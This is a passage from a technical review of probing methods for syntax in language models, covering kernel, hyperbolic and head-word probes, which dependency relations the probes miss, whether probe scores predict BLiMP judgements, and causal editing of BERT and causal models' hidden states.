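The head-word probe's UAS was also generally higher than the structural probe's UUAS, although UAS is the stricter measure. That fits the parser probe's result, since the parser probe and the head-word probe are both trained directly on links. But the head-word probe was also trained to attach punctuation, which the structural probe's UUAS excludes, so the two scores may cover different links. The head words it picks also don't have to form a tree. A fair comparison would exclude punctuation from both scores and ignore direction. The head-word probe suits studies that need directions but not labels.

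### Kernel probes

White and colleagues tested whether BERT encodes syntax in a non-linear form. They replaced the structural probe's distance with one based on a kernel, a function that measures similarity between two vectors. Their best results came from the radial-basis kernel, which gives

d_kernel(i,j)² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the scale. The probe has the same number of parameters as the structural probe. On multilingual BERT it raised UUAS in all six languages tested, from 57.96 to 62.77 in English and by 8.44 points in Tamil. White and colleagues concluded that at least part of BERT's syntactic knowledge has a non-linear encoding.

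The formula does not support that conclusion. The kernel distance always rises when the linear structural probe's distance rises, so with the same matrix B, the two probes rank word pairs by distance in the same order and recover the same spanning tree.

The gain must therefore come from training, which finds a better B. According to White and colleagues, this could happen because the kernel distance levels off for words that are far apart, so training concentrates on nearby words, which matter most for UUAS. They also added penalties that keep B small or low in rank. As with the parser, distance correlation did not consistently improve along with UUAS, and in English it fell from 0.738 to 0.721.

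*Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024) simplifies these probes by applying the non-linear function to each word's vector before measuring the distance. This can change the order of the distances, so, unlike the radial-basis kernel, it can produce trees that no linear probe would. The polynomial version uses ‖φ(Bh_i) − φ(Bh_j)‖ with φ(x) = (x + c)^d. The radial-basis version, as printed, turns each word into a single number. This places all the words on one line, where the minimum spanning tree is always a chain, so the code is worth checking before use.

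### The hyperbolic probe

*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* changes the space itself. Its probe uses two matrices to map hidden states into the Poincaré ball, a model of curved space inside a sphere of radius 1. The standard distance between two points x and y in the ball is

d(x,y) = arcosh(1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²)))

Near the edge, the terms in the denominator approach zero and distances grow rapidly, which leaves room for a tree whose number of words multiplies at each level. The same Euclidean gap between two points is a larger distance near the edge than at the centre, so pairs of points can rank differently than they would by Euclidean distance. The probe can therefore recover different trees, and the paper's aim was to recover deeper syntax than the structural probe does.

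The paper tests the probe on ELMo and BERT with 64 dimensions. It also fits the probe to ELMo's context-free layer 0, a control that any more flexible probe should have. A probe that finds good trees there has probably learned to parse. For a causal model, the token embeddings can serve as this control.

The original kernel and hyperbolic papers contain no results on causal models, and Agarwal and colleagues used neither probe. The hyperbolic probe would be the more informative one to try on a causal model, because the structural probe can already produce any tree that the radial-basis kernel can.

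### Which probe to use

Fitting the structural probe alongside any other design takes little extra compute and keeps the results comparable with earlier work. Both probes should use the same layer, treebank and treatment of punctuation. In the table, "parser loss" means the structural probe's matrix trained with the structured perceptron.

| Purpose | Probe | Scores to report | Causal models tested |
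|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with earlier scores, or test whether distances match the tree | Structural | UUAS and distance correlation | Many, including GPT-2, GPT-J, Llama and Mistral |
| Recover as many links as possible with a linear map | Parser loss | UUAS, and distance correlation before and after building the tree | GPT-2 |
| Recover labels and directions | Polar | LAS and UUAS | Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, among others |
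| Recover directions without labels | Head-word | UAS, and UUAS without punctuation | The 21 in Agarwal and colleagues |
| Count the directions the tree uses, or test their overlap with word meaning | Orthogonal | Distance correlation and number of dimensions kept | The 21 in Agarwal and colleagues, for UUAS only |
| Compare with earlier labelled results in several languages | DepProbe | LAS and UAS | Those in Arps and colleagues |
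| Test whether a curved space fits the tree better | Hyperbolic | UUAS and distance correlation, with token embeddings as a control | None in the original paper |

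## Which syntactic links the probe misses

GPT-2-base's probe missed about 7,550 of the 33,686 development links at its peak UUAS of 77.6% in the five-model comparison. UUAS is an average, so it doesn't show which links were missed. Two models with the same UUAS could miss quite different links, and a gap of a few points could come from one common construction or from many.

Existing figures give a rough estimate of how many longer links the GPT-2 probe finds. In Hewitt and Manning's newspaper data, about 49% of the true links join adjacent words. If the probe found all of those, it must also have found about 56% of the longer links to reach 77.6% overall. If it found 95% of the adjacent links, the figure for longer links would be 61%. Vigneaux and colleagues plotted accuracy against linear distance for their five models. In each, accuracy falls steeply over the first few words and then almost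 levels off.

### Scores for each relation

Vigneaux and colleagues also split UUAS by type of relation. For a relation λ, such as "subject", the score is

UASL(λ) = (links labelled λ that the predicted tree contains) / (all true links labelled λ)

The probe never sees labels during training, so UASL measures how easily it recovers a relation's links, not whether it can name the relation. UUAS is the average of these scores, weighted by each relation's share of the links, w(λ):

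UUAS = Σ w(λ) · UASL(λ)

The table gives examples from BERT-base. The length column shows the linear distance that 90% of a relation's links do not exceed.

| Relation | Example | Development links | Length | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expression | "as well as" | 51 | 1 | Among the best |
| Passive auxiliary | "was eaten" | 286 | 2 | Among the best |
| Expletive | "there is" | 32 | 4 | Among the best |
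| Adjective | "old boats" | 2,506 | 2 | Upper middle |
| Relative clause | "the cookies he ate" | 290 | 9 | Lower middle |
| Coordination | "cookies and milk" | 1,009 | 13 | Lower middle |
| Parataxis | "I learned my lesson: don't forget" | 56 | 17 | Among the worst |
| Adverbial clause | "burned because I forgot" | 293 | 17 | Worst |

A relation's frequency does not explain its score. Passive auxiliaries, relative clauses and adverbial clauses are about equally common, but the probe does very well on passive auxiliaries and badly on adverbial clauses. Vigneaux and colleagues plot the relations between verbs and their subjects, objects and complements for GPT-2 and GPT-J, and find broadly the same order as in BERT. Clauses that act as subjects score lowest in that group, but the development set has only 15 of them, so a single link changes their score by almost 7 points.

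The worst relations barely affect UUAS. Adverbial clauses and parataxis together account for 349 links, so even if GPT-2's probe missed all of them, they would make up less than 5% of its misses. Six common relations account for 57% of the links: prepositions, their objects, determiners, noun compounds, subjects and adjectives. A 10-point drop on prepositions lowers UUAS by 1.1 points, while the same drop on adverbial clauses lowers it by less than 0.1. A replication should therefore report each relation's share of the misses alongside its UASL:

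share of misses = w(λ) · (1 − UASL(λ)) / (1 − UUAS)

### Length and the variety of head words

Vigneaux and colleagues used a regression to explain why UASL varies so much across 42 relations. Two of its three predictors describe length: the mean and the standard deviation of the logarithm of linear distance. The third measures how varied a relation's head words are:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σ_y Z(x,y) p(y)

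Here p(x) is the share of the relation's links that have x as their head, and Z(x,y) is the similarity of two words' FastText vectors, from 0 to 1. Suppose a relation has only two head words, both equally common. If the words are unrelated (similarity 0), H is 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.8, H is only 0.15 bits, because the two words are treated as nearly the same head.

| Model | Head variety, per bit | Mean log distance | Spread of log distance | R² |
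|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | −0.082 | −0.252 | +0.163 | 0.736 |
| GPT-2-base | −0.076 | −0.218 | +0.143 | 0.744 |
| GPT-J-6B | −0.069 | −0.193 | +0.125 | 0.746 |

Doubling the length of every link in a relation adds about 0.69 to the mean log distance and leaves the spread unchanged. According to the regression, this change would lower the relation's UASL by about 17 points in BERT, 15 in GPT-2 and 13 in GPT-J. One extra bit of head variety would lower UASL by 7 or 8 points.

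The positive effect of spread looks odd at first, but it follows from the way accuracy levels off. Compare a relation whose links all span three words with one whose links are split equally between lengths 1 and 9. Both have the same mean log distance. If the probe found 95% of links at length 1, 65% at length 3 and 55% at length 9, it would recover 65% of the first relation and 75% of the second. (These percentages are invented.)

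The regression weights each relation by its number of links, so an R² of 0.74 mainly describes the common relations, and individual relations can behave differently. For negation, copulas and auxiliaries in BERT, accuracy falls almost exactly in line with log distance. For clauses that complement a verb, as in "I think he needs cookies", accuracy hardly falls, although these links are among the longest in the treebank. A clause is very likely to follow a verb such as "think", which may help the model connect the two verbs at any distance.

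### Head variety as a limit on abstraction

Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of head variety as a measure of how far language models fall short of abstract syntax. A fully abstract representation of "object of" would work equally well for "eat" and "postpone", so the variety of verbs would not matter. They conjecture that the difficulty arises in the attention steps. Earlier research on BERT found that in most attention heads that track syntax, the dependent attends to its head word. This attention pattern may be harder to learn when the possible head words have very different vectors.

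The coefficient is reliable as a description. It is negative in all five models, and in BERT it hardly changes when the researchers measure similarity with the model's own vectors instead of FastText's. The pattern disappears in the model pretrained on shuffled sentences, but that model's scores are at chance, so there is little variation to explain.

The interpretation is less secure, because relations with varied heads may be harder for other reasons. A determiner's head is nearly always a noun, usually the next one in the sentence. A preposition can attach to a noun or a verb, and in "saw the man with the telescope" both "saw" and "man" are possible heads. Any parser would make more mistakes on prepositions than on determiners, however abstract its grammar. Running the same regression on a conventional parser's scores would help check this. If head variety had a similar coefficient for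 that parser, the effect would probably reflect the ambiguity of English rather than a weakness specific to language models.

Vigneaux and colleagues found no comparable effect for the variety of dependents. This counts against the explanation that a linear map struggles with any relation that covers a wide vocabulary. If that were so, varied dependents should do as much harm as varied heads, because the probe treats the two words in a pair symmetrically. The asymmetry fits the attention conjecture, but it also fits an explanation based on ambiguity, in which the difficulty lies in picking each word's single head from the candidates.

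A more direct test of abstraction would examine a single relation. A researcher could take objects at a fixed distance from their verb and compare the probe's accuracy for verbs that often have objects in its training set with its accuracy for verbs that rarely or never do. Lower accuracy for the second group would show that recovery depends on particular words, while equal accuracy would suggest that the regression had picked up something else.

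### Sentences that separate distance from depth

Natural text also makes it hard to separate the effects of length and depth, because deeply nested words tend to occur in long sentences. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* addresses this with 80,000 sentences generated from templates. Its probes, trained on UD-EWT with vectors from Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and BERT-large, had to find the link between subject and verb in four kinds of sentence:

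| Construction | Example | What changes as it grows |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | Distance from subject to verb, and the number of other nouns |
| Centre-embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | Depth, with the inner pairs closer together |
| Right-branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | Depth, with each subject next to its verb |
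| Adverb fillers | The mouse quickly and silently moves | Distance, with no extra nouns |

The effect of distance is clearest with the adverb fillers. At a linear distance of three words, accuracy on the subject–verb link had already fallen by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Distance may not be the only cause, because each adverb is also another word the probe can link to the subject. If the probe places "mouse" closer to "quickly" than to "moves", the spanning tree can connect the subject through the adverb and miss the true link. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's. The paper suggests that learning labels and directions makes the polar probe rely less on how close words are.

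Right-branching sentences isolate the effect of depth better, because each subject stays next to its verb. Accuracy still fell in the deeper clauses, though it partly recovered in the last one. The paper compares this U-shape to human memory for lists, in which people remember the first and last items best. A simpler explanation for the recovery is that the last verb in the templates is the only one with no clause attached to it, so fewer words are candidates for a link with it.

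In centre-embedded sentences, the more deeply embedded a subject and its verb are, the closer together they are. In the example above, "fox" and "protects" form the deepest pair and are adjacent, "cat" and "chases" are five positions apart, and "mouse" and "moves" are nine apart. The probes did better on the deeper pairs within these sentences, so distance reduced their accuracy more than depth did.

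On natural sentences from UD-EWT, both distance and depth lowered accuracy. At ten links below the root, the probe did no better than raw activations. Few sentences are that deep, so this does little to explain a model's low overall UUAS, but it is a reason not to use the probe to study deep nesting.

Predictability affected accuracy far less than distance and depth did. In template sentences with one prepositional phrase, accuracy rose slightly when the head was less predictable and fell when the dependent was less predictable. A classifier trained to predict which links the polar probe would find also relied mainly on distance and depth.

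### Nouns that compete for the verb

A single prepositional phrase can cause errors. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the correct tree links "mouse" to both "moves" and "cat", but the probe tends to link "moves" to both nouns. Because a tree can't contain loops, the wrong link between "cat" and "moves" replaces the correct link between "mouse" and "cat". The paper also reports errors in the link between the preposition and its noun. Wrong parses outnumbered correct ones even though the subject–verb link was often present, so scoring only that link would miss some of the errors.

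The polar probe also made more mistakes when the subject and the intervening noun were both singular or both plural than when they differed in number, as in "The mouse by the cats moves", where only "mouse" agrees with the verb. It made more mistakes, too, when the verb had the wrong form for its subject, as in "The mouse by the cats move", where the verb agrees with "cats" instead. Both results suggest that the intervening noun interferes more when it agrees with the verb.

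People make similar mistakes. In psycholinguistic studies, an intervening noun can lead speakers to choose the wrong verb form and readers to misinterpret a sentence, especially an ungrammatical one. The paper compares its probes with these published findings, not with people reading the same sentences, and it calls the resemblance superficial. The probe usually gets the tree wrong when there is a single prepositional phrase, which gives readers no trouble.

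The problem was somewhat milder in BERT-large. The causal mask may contribute to the problem, since Llama-2 and Mistral can adjust only the vector for "moves", while BERT can also adjust the vectors for the two nouns. But BERT still made the error, so the mask can't be the whole cause.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* suggests three main causes for these failures:

- The training links are mostly between adjacent words, so the probe may learn to favour short links.
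- The model may encode syntax non-linearly, in which case a linear probe would distort it.
- The model itself may represent some sentences incorrectly.

The first explanation is the easiest to test. A researcher could retrain the probe with extra weight on long links, then test it on natural sentences it has not seen. If accuracy on long links rose substantially, the model's vectors must already have contained the information. If it did not, the other two explanations would become more likely.

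### Complement size

A probe's distances can also vary where the dependency tree's are equal, as they did in Chen and Chin's three types of question. Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT’s Word Representations*, had already tested the same types on BERT: "What did she see him eat?" (a bare complement) and versions with "expect him to eat" (an infinitive) or "think he ate" (a finite clause).

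In each question, "what" is the object of the last verb, so the two are always one step apart in the dependency tree. Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program, a theory of grammar, gives the bare complement the least hidden structure of the three and the finite clause the most. In Kennedy's trees, "what" and the last verb are about 11 steps apart with the bare complement, 13 with the middle one and 15 with the finite clause. If BERT encodes this structure, a probe trained only on dependency trees might still predict larger distances for larger complements.

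Kennedy tested Hewitt and Manning's original probe for layer 16 of BERT-large on 18,252 questions, including some with two embedded clauses. The probe linked "what" to the right verb in only 4,034 of them (22%), even though its UUAS on newspaper text is above 80%. Kennedy attributes the errors to the distance between the two words and to how rare such questions are in newspapers.

The analysis of predicted distances covers only those 4,034 questions. In Kennedy's regression, the differences between complements depend on linear distance. At a linear distance of seven, the predicted distance between "what" and the verb is about 0.17 greater in a finite clause than in a bare complement, and almost the same in an infinitive as in a bare complement. At shorter linear distances, the predicted distance is smaller for the infinitive than for the bare complement, and at longer ones it is larger. This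 is reasonable evidence that the probe responds to whether the clause is finite, but weak evidence for three sizes of complement. Kennedy argues against finiteness as a rival explanation because the two non-finite types differ significantly, but the direction of that difference changes with linear distance.

Keeping only the correctly linked questions may also have distorted the comparison. At a linear distance of eight, the probe linked the right words in 8% of bare complements, 42% of infinitives and 14% of finite clauses. A link is more likely to enter the spanning tree if its predicted distance is small, so keeping a smaller share of a group's questions tends to lower its average predicted distance. Bare complements had the smallest share kept at that length, which could make their linked words look closer than they are. Measuring the distance in every question would avoid this.

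A companion study, *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models* (Kennedy, 2025), extended the method to causal models. It compared pairs such as "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him", using 33,120 sentences and probes on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. The two sentences have the same dependency tree, but many generative theories give "wanted" a larger complement than "seemed". Distances between content words in the main and embedded clauses supported the difference these theories predict, but distances to the word "to" did not follow it in the same way.

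In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, "They" has the same hidden state in both sentences, so any difference in its distance to "annoy" must come from the vector for "annoy". That vector can also reflect the difference in meaning between wanting and seeming. With only six verbs of each type, the effects of meaning and complement size are hard to separate.

### Wh-movement and phases

Chen and Chin tested 13 causal models and measured distances in every question, whether or not the probe parsed it correctly. Besides the distance from "what" to the embedded subject, they measured the distance between the embedded subject and its verb ("him" and "eat", or "he" and "ate"). They treat the subject and verb as joined by a single link in all three types of question. In every model and at most layers, the predicted distance between subject and verb was shorter in the finite clause and longer in the infinitive than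 in the bare complement. The median changes ranged from −0.10 to −0.29 for finite clauses and from +0.08 to +0.31 for infinitives. The effects are modest, since Chen and Chin report typical baseline distances of 2 to 3.

The word "to" could explain why the distance between subject and verb grows in the infinitive, but not why it shrinks in the finite clause, since the two words are adjacent in both "him eat" and "he ate". Chen and Chin's explanation uses phases, the units in which Minimalist grammar assembles a sentence. They assume that two words in the same completed phase have more similar representations. In a finite clause, the subject and verb share a phase but also have a phase boundary between them. The explanation works only if sharing a phase affects the distance more than the boundary does, which phase theory does not imply.

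They also ran two checks. In the first, they used "expect" as the main verb for both clause types, as in "What did she expect he ate?" The infinitive still had the larger distance in all 13 models, by 0.19 to 0.39, so the choice of main verb does not explain the result. In the second, they replaced the main verb's hidden state with one from a different type of question and left the words unchanged. For example, they put the hidden state for "think" into a question with "expect". Phase theory, with their added assumption, predicts that this swap will move "what" further from the embedded subject and bring the subject closer to its verb, and that the reverse swap will do the opposite. All four changes went in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models, typically by 0.2 to 0.6. Swapping in a verb of the same type had much smaller effects.

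The swap rules out explanations based on the words of the embedded clause, but the annotation scheme may still explain part of the result. Kennedy's dependency trees for the same kinds of question attach "him" to "see" or "expect", as the main verb's object. On that analysis, "him" and "eat" are two links apart, while "he" and "ate" are one link apart. A probe that had learned ordinary dependency distances would predict a shorter distance in the finite clause even if phases played no role. Chen and Chin checked their distances with an automatic parser that usually attached "him" to "eat". They dropped "convince" and "require" from their materials because the parser attached the following noun to the main verb.

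This explanation does not cover all the evidence. If "him" depends on the main verb, it is three links from "what", while "he" is only two, so the pronoun should be closer to "what" in finite clauses. Chen and Chin found the reverse in all 13 models. This part of their evidence, the part that agrees with Kennedy's result for BERT, therefore holds under either analysis. Checking how UD-EWT, the treebank used to train these probes, annotates "see", "expect", "want" and "allow" when a noun and another verb follow could settle the rest.

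## Whether the recovered trees explain the model's grammatical behaviour

Chen and Chin replaced one verb's hidden state with another's and found that the probe's distances changed, but they did not measure whether the models' predictions changed too. Showing that a model uses the tree a probe recovers requires evidence about the model's output. For example, the model might judge sentences better when the recovered tree is right, or editing the tree might change what the model predicts.

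A high probe score also doesn't show how much of a hidden state syntax accounts for. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual direction of probing by predicting the hidden states of BERT and a speech model from features of the words. They then removed one set of features at a time to measure how much worse the predictions became. Syntactic features and word vectors each contributed something the other could not replace. But the syntactic set included each word's position and the sentence's length, so part of its contribution may come from word order. The method is also observational, so it can't show whether a model uses a feature.

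### Grammatical judgements across 32 models

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether models with better trees make better grammatical judgements. They measured those judgements with BLiMP, which has 67 test suites of 1,000 sentence pairs, grouped into 13 grammatical phenomena. In each pair, one sentence is grammatical and the other is not:

- The prints of every vase aggravate Nina.
- The prints of every vase aggravates Nina.

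A model is counted as correct on a pair if it gives the first sentence a higher probability than the second. For causal models, the researchers added up the tokens' log-probabilities. For the others, they used a substitute for this sum, hiding each token in turn and adding up the log-probabilities the model gave to the hidden tokens.

They tested 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters: 21 causal models, 7 encoders and 4 encoder–decoders. For each model, they ran the structural, orthogonal and head-word probes on the grammatical sentences and averaged the scores. They then fitted a straight line predicting BLiMP accuracy from the probe score, with one data point per model.

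A model with better word vectors in general might do well on both measures, so the researchers added a control probe. It predicts the distance between two words in GloVe, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. They used only pairs with the same part-of-speech tag, so that the probe could not succeed by separating nouns from verbs. To check that the probe ignored context, they had GPT-4o write ten varied sentences for each of 500 words. After the probe's transformation, each word's vectors hardly varied between sentences. The check would be more convincing if they had compared this variation with that between different words, because a transformation that shrinks every distance would also reduce it.

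None of the syntax probes significantly predicted overall BLiMP accuracy:

| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, at the structural probe's best layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, at the head-word probe's best layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

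A slope of 0.133 means that a model with 10 points more UUAS has, on average, 1.3 points more BLiMP accuracy. Only a control probe gave a significant overall result, and its slope was small.

Of the 13 phenomena, only anaphor agreement had a significant relationship with a syntax probe. Anaphor agreement is the match between a word such as "themselves" and the noun it refers to. The slope was 0.165 for the structural probe (p = 0.019) and 0.173 for the orthogonal probe (p = 0.002). But the control probe, which has no syntactic basis, also significantly predicted accuracy on one phenomenon, irregular forms such as "broken" instead of "broke" (p = 0.009). Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a probe can match a grammatical test by chance, so the result for anaphor agreement is probably spurious.

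The control weakens that result less than this suggests, because it did not predict anaphor agreement and adding it to the regression left the structural probe's slope almost unchanged, at 0.168 (p = 0.040). Stronger reasons for doubt are that accuracy on anaphor agreement ranges only from about 93% to 100%, so a few models could determine the slope, and that the head-word probe found no significant relationship. The structural and orthogonal probes agreed, but their scores are so closely correlated (0.87) that they hardly count as separate evidence.

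### What the weak correlation leaves open

Agarwal and colleagues argue that their negative result pre-empts the question of whether models use the recovered trees. But the result is too imprecise to rule out a useful relationship between UUAS and BLiMP accuracy. The structural probe's slope and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval for the slope of about −0.04 to 0.30. Ten extra points of UUAS could therefore correspond to almost no change in BLiMP accuracy or to a gain of 3 points, which would be substantial because the models' overall accuracies range only from roughly 78% to 86%. The corresponding correlation is about 0.28, and a study would need nearly 100 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting one that size. This study has 32 models, and many come from the same families, so they provide less information than 32 independent models would.

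A correlation across models can also miss a relationship that exists within each model. Tokenizer differences and the subtraction of word embeddings can change a model's UUAS without changing how well it judges sentences. This noise would weaken the correlation between the two even if every model relied on its tree equally.

The probe may also miss some of a model's syntactic information. A model could judge agreement using a feature that marks the subject as plural, without placing the subject near its verb in the probe's space. The probe's UUAS would then be a poor guide to the model's judgements, even though the model relied on syntax.

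### Tests within a single model

Agarwal and colleagues also looked for the relationship inside individual models. They chose four difficult suites, two on subject–verb agreement and two on questions such as "who" clauses. In each sentence, they identified the link that should matter most for the judgement, such as the one between "prints" and "aggravate" in "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina". They then tested whether the probe finding this link was associated with the model judging the pair correctly.

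In three of the four suites, for most models, the probe succeeded and the model failed, or the reverse, in about 40–60% of cases. This disagreement rate is a poor measure of how the two are related, even though it looks like chance. Suppose a probe finds the link in 45% of sentences and the model judges 75% of pairs correctly. If the two were unrelated, they would disagree in 52.5% of cases. If they disagreed in 40%, the model would be right on 89% of the pairs where the probe found the link and on 64% of the others. That 25-point difference would be strong evidence of a relationship, although Agarwal and colleagues count 40% disagreement as a mismatch. A replication should report the model's accuracy separately for sentences where the probe found the link and those where it didn't.

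For causal models, the agreement test also examines the parse too late. The model chooses between "aggravate" and "aggravates" using the hidden state of "vase", the word before the verb. The probe needs the hidden state of the verb itself, which the model computes only after the verb has appeared. A missing link between "prints" and "aggravate" therefore can't have caused a wrong choice of verb, though both could result from poor hidden states earlier in the sentence. A better test would examine the parse just before the verb, as Eisape and colleagues do with their probes for unfinished parses.

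Timing is less of a problem in the "who" suites. In "Marcus had remembered who some lady disliked", the link joins "who" to "disliked". Replacing "who" with "that" makes the sentence ungrammatical, because "disliked" then has no object. A causal model can detect this when it predicts the full stop, by which point it has a hidden state for "disliked".

In the last test, the researchers compared each model's UUAS on the pairs it judged correctly with its UUAS on the pairs it got wrong, in each of the 67 suites. UUAS was significantly higher on the correct pairs for at least five models in only 8 suites, and for at least one model in 26.

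This test could also miss a real relationship. If a model gets 97% of a 1,000-pair suite right, only 30 wrong pairs are left for the comparison. UUAS also counts every link equally. "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" has six links, and only one joins the verb to its subject, but missing that link lowers the score no more than missing the one between "every" and "vase".

Within-model tests avoid comparing models with different tokenizers or training data. Accuracies on the four difficult suites also span a much wider range than on BLiMP as a whole, so a lack of variation is a less likely explanation there. But none of these tests can show whether the model uses syntactic information that the probe does not recover. To test that, researchers have to change the hidden states.

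### Editing the parse in BERT

*What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) used ambiguous sentences in which the correct missing word depends on the parse. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", "were" fits if the woman saw both of them falling, and "was" if she saw the boy, and the dog was falling.

They fitted a probe to one layer of BERT-large and used it to edit that layer's hidden states. Let h′ be the edited hidden states, p the probe, s′ the tree distances or depths in the desired parse, and L the error between them. The method repeats the step

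h′ ← h′ − η ∇L(p(h′), s′)

until the error stops falling, where η sets the size of the step. The probe and the language model stay fixed. BERT's remaining layers then process the edited states, and the researchers measure the probability of each possible missing word.

The edits worked best with a three-layer non-linear distance probe. On 243 sentences like the one above, editing towards the plural parse made plural verbs significantly more likely at layers including 6 to 14. A second set of 60 sentences gave similar results. In "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", editing towards one parse made adverbs such as "suddenly" more likely, while editing towards the other made nouns and pronouns more likely.

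This is much better evidence that the model uses the recovered trees than a high UUAS is, because the model's predictions for the same sentence changed with the parse. But linear distance probes had a weaker effect than non-linear ones, and depth probes had no consistent effect.

The effect of the edits also depended on the model. The probes recovered trees well from a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions, but the edits had small and inconsistent effects on its answers. These effects depended more on the choice of layer than on the choice of parse. Tucker and colleagues suggested that this model might not use the syntactic information that the probes detected.

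The positive result has another possible explanation. Editing the hidden state at the blank could make it more like that of a plural verb, because plural verbs often occur with joined subjects such as "the boy and the dog". BERT would then predict "were" without using the tree. Editing only the hidden states at the other words would test this.

### Redundant copies and dropout probes

A failed edit can also be a false negative. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* that a model may hold the same syntactic information in several parts of its hidden state. If the probe reads one copy and the model uses another, editing the probe's copy changes the recovered tree but not the model's output.

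The problem is easy to see in an ordinary structural probe. The gradient of its predicted distance with respect to the hidden state of word i is

2BᵀB(h_i − h_j)

Every such gradient lies in the row space of B, which has at most 64 dimensions for a rank-64 probe. On Llama-2-7B, whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, the edits would leave at least 98.4% of the space's dimensions unchanged.

Tucker and colleagues looked for redundancy in BERT-base by splitting the hidden state in half and estimating how much information each half contained about word depth. For the original model, they estimated 2.2 nats for the first half, 2.6 for the second and 2.7 for the whole vector. If the halves held completely separate information, the whole would have contained about 4.8 nats. The absolute values look too high, because a word's depth can supply 2.7 nats only if there are at least 15 possible depths,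 all about equally common. Still, adding the other half increased the estimate only slightly, which suggests that the two halves contain overlapping information.

To solve this, the researchers trained the probe with dropout on its input. This forces the probe to learn from every part of the input that contains syntactic information, so an edit should change all the copies of that information. They used dropout with three-layer non-linear probes and switched it off while making the edits.

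Dropout changed both of the earlier negative results. In the original BERT, depth probes had little or no effect without dropout but a clear effect when dropout hid 40% of the input. In a question-answering version of BERT, the edits made with dropout affected the answers to questions such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" The effects were smaller for relative clauses and for phrases such as "with the telescope".

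Besides adding dropout, the researchers trained these probes for up to 100 epochs instead of 30. A distance probe trained this long without dropout also had a small effect on the question-answering model, but the effect shrank when they went back to 30 epochs. Dropout made the probes less accurate at parsing, so the probe with the highest UUAS is not necessarily the best one for finding what a model uses.

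Editing the hidden states towards the correct parse also raised the question-answering model's score on 288 prompts such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" An improvement is harder to attribute to general disruption of the hidden states.

The result did not extend to two versions of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ambiguous sentences, the edits never moved their output probabilities by more than 1%, even with dropout. On another 486 prompts, one of these models was already 99% accurate, so editing towards the correct parse could hardly improve its accuracy. Edits towards the wrong parse would have tested that model better. All these results come from BERT, so they don't show that causal models use the trees that structural probes recover from them.

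### Interventions in causal models

Redundant copies might also explain why Eisape and colleagues' edits through the geometric probe did not change GPT-2's predictions as expected.

Work on newer causal models has examined narrower properties than a full tree. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested whether models can identify who is meant to leave in "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave". The answer is Mary, the nearest noun, in the first sentence and John in the second. The study compared the models' answers with the predictions of linear classifiers trained on their hidden states, using 48 items in English, Chinese and German.

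The gap between the classifier's accuracy and the model's was clearest in Qwen3-14B Instruct. When the correct answer was the more distant noun, the model chose the right paraphrase only 58% of the time, although the classifier reached 100%. When the answer was the nearest noun, the model reached 96%. The classifier also worked on sentences with verbs it had not seen in training, so memorised verbs don't explain its success. The model's hidden states therefore contained information that it often failed to use in its answers.

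The smaller models provide weaker evidence. For them, the classifiers' success on the harder sentences depended on recognising particular verbs. Lu and colleagues also report only the best score over all layers and five combinations of word vectors. For Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, this is the best of at least 80 classifiers. If those classifiers were independent and guessing, the best would be expected to score about 67% on 48 items. The best score for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B was 62.5%, which could easily be chance.

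In their interventions, moving hidden states along the direction the classifier had learned did not change the answers, but replacing whole hidden states raised accuracy on the harder questions by 37 points. In the instruction-tuned models, replacement worked best about ten layers after the layer where the classifier had done best. A researcher who edits only the classifier's best layer could therefore miss a real effect.

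This study can't settle whether models use dependency trees, because the two sentences about John and Mary have the same tree distances. Training a structural probe on those distances doesn't teach it to distinguish the two sentences.

*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) extracted steering vectors from example sentences. Researchers add these vectors to a model's hidden states to influence its behaviour. Editing how strongly the vectors encoded a verb's preference for one sentence structure predictably changed which structures large language models later preferred. This shows that a graded property of individual verbs affects the models' grammatical choices, but the study did not test whether distances between words do.

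### How to test a structural probe's tree in a causal model

A limited search found no study that edits a structural probe's subspace in a Llama-class model and then measures the model's predictions. The ambiguous sentences from the BERT studies would suit this test, because the verb can come immediately after the edited words. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog", the two parses require different distances between the same words:

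| Pair | If "were falling" follows | If "was falling" follows |
|---|---|---|
| saw–boy | 2 | 1 |
| boy–dog | 1 | 3 |
| saw–dog | 3 | 2 |

A researcher could edit the hidden states towards each set of distances and measure the change in

log P(were) − log P(was)

The value should be higher after edits towards the first parse. The test should cover every layer from the probe's best one onwards, and it needs several controls:

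- **Random edits.** Changes of the same size in 64 random directions would show how much any disturbance affects the prediction.
- **The last word.** The model predicts the verb from the hidden state of "dog", so an edit there could add a plural feature directly. Leaving that state unchanged would show whether the edited tree has an effect through the earlier words.
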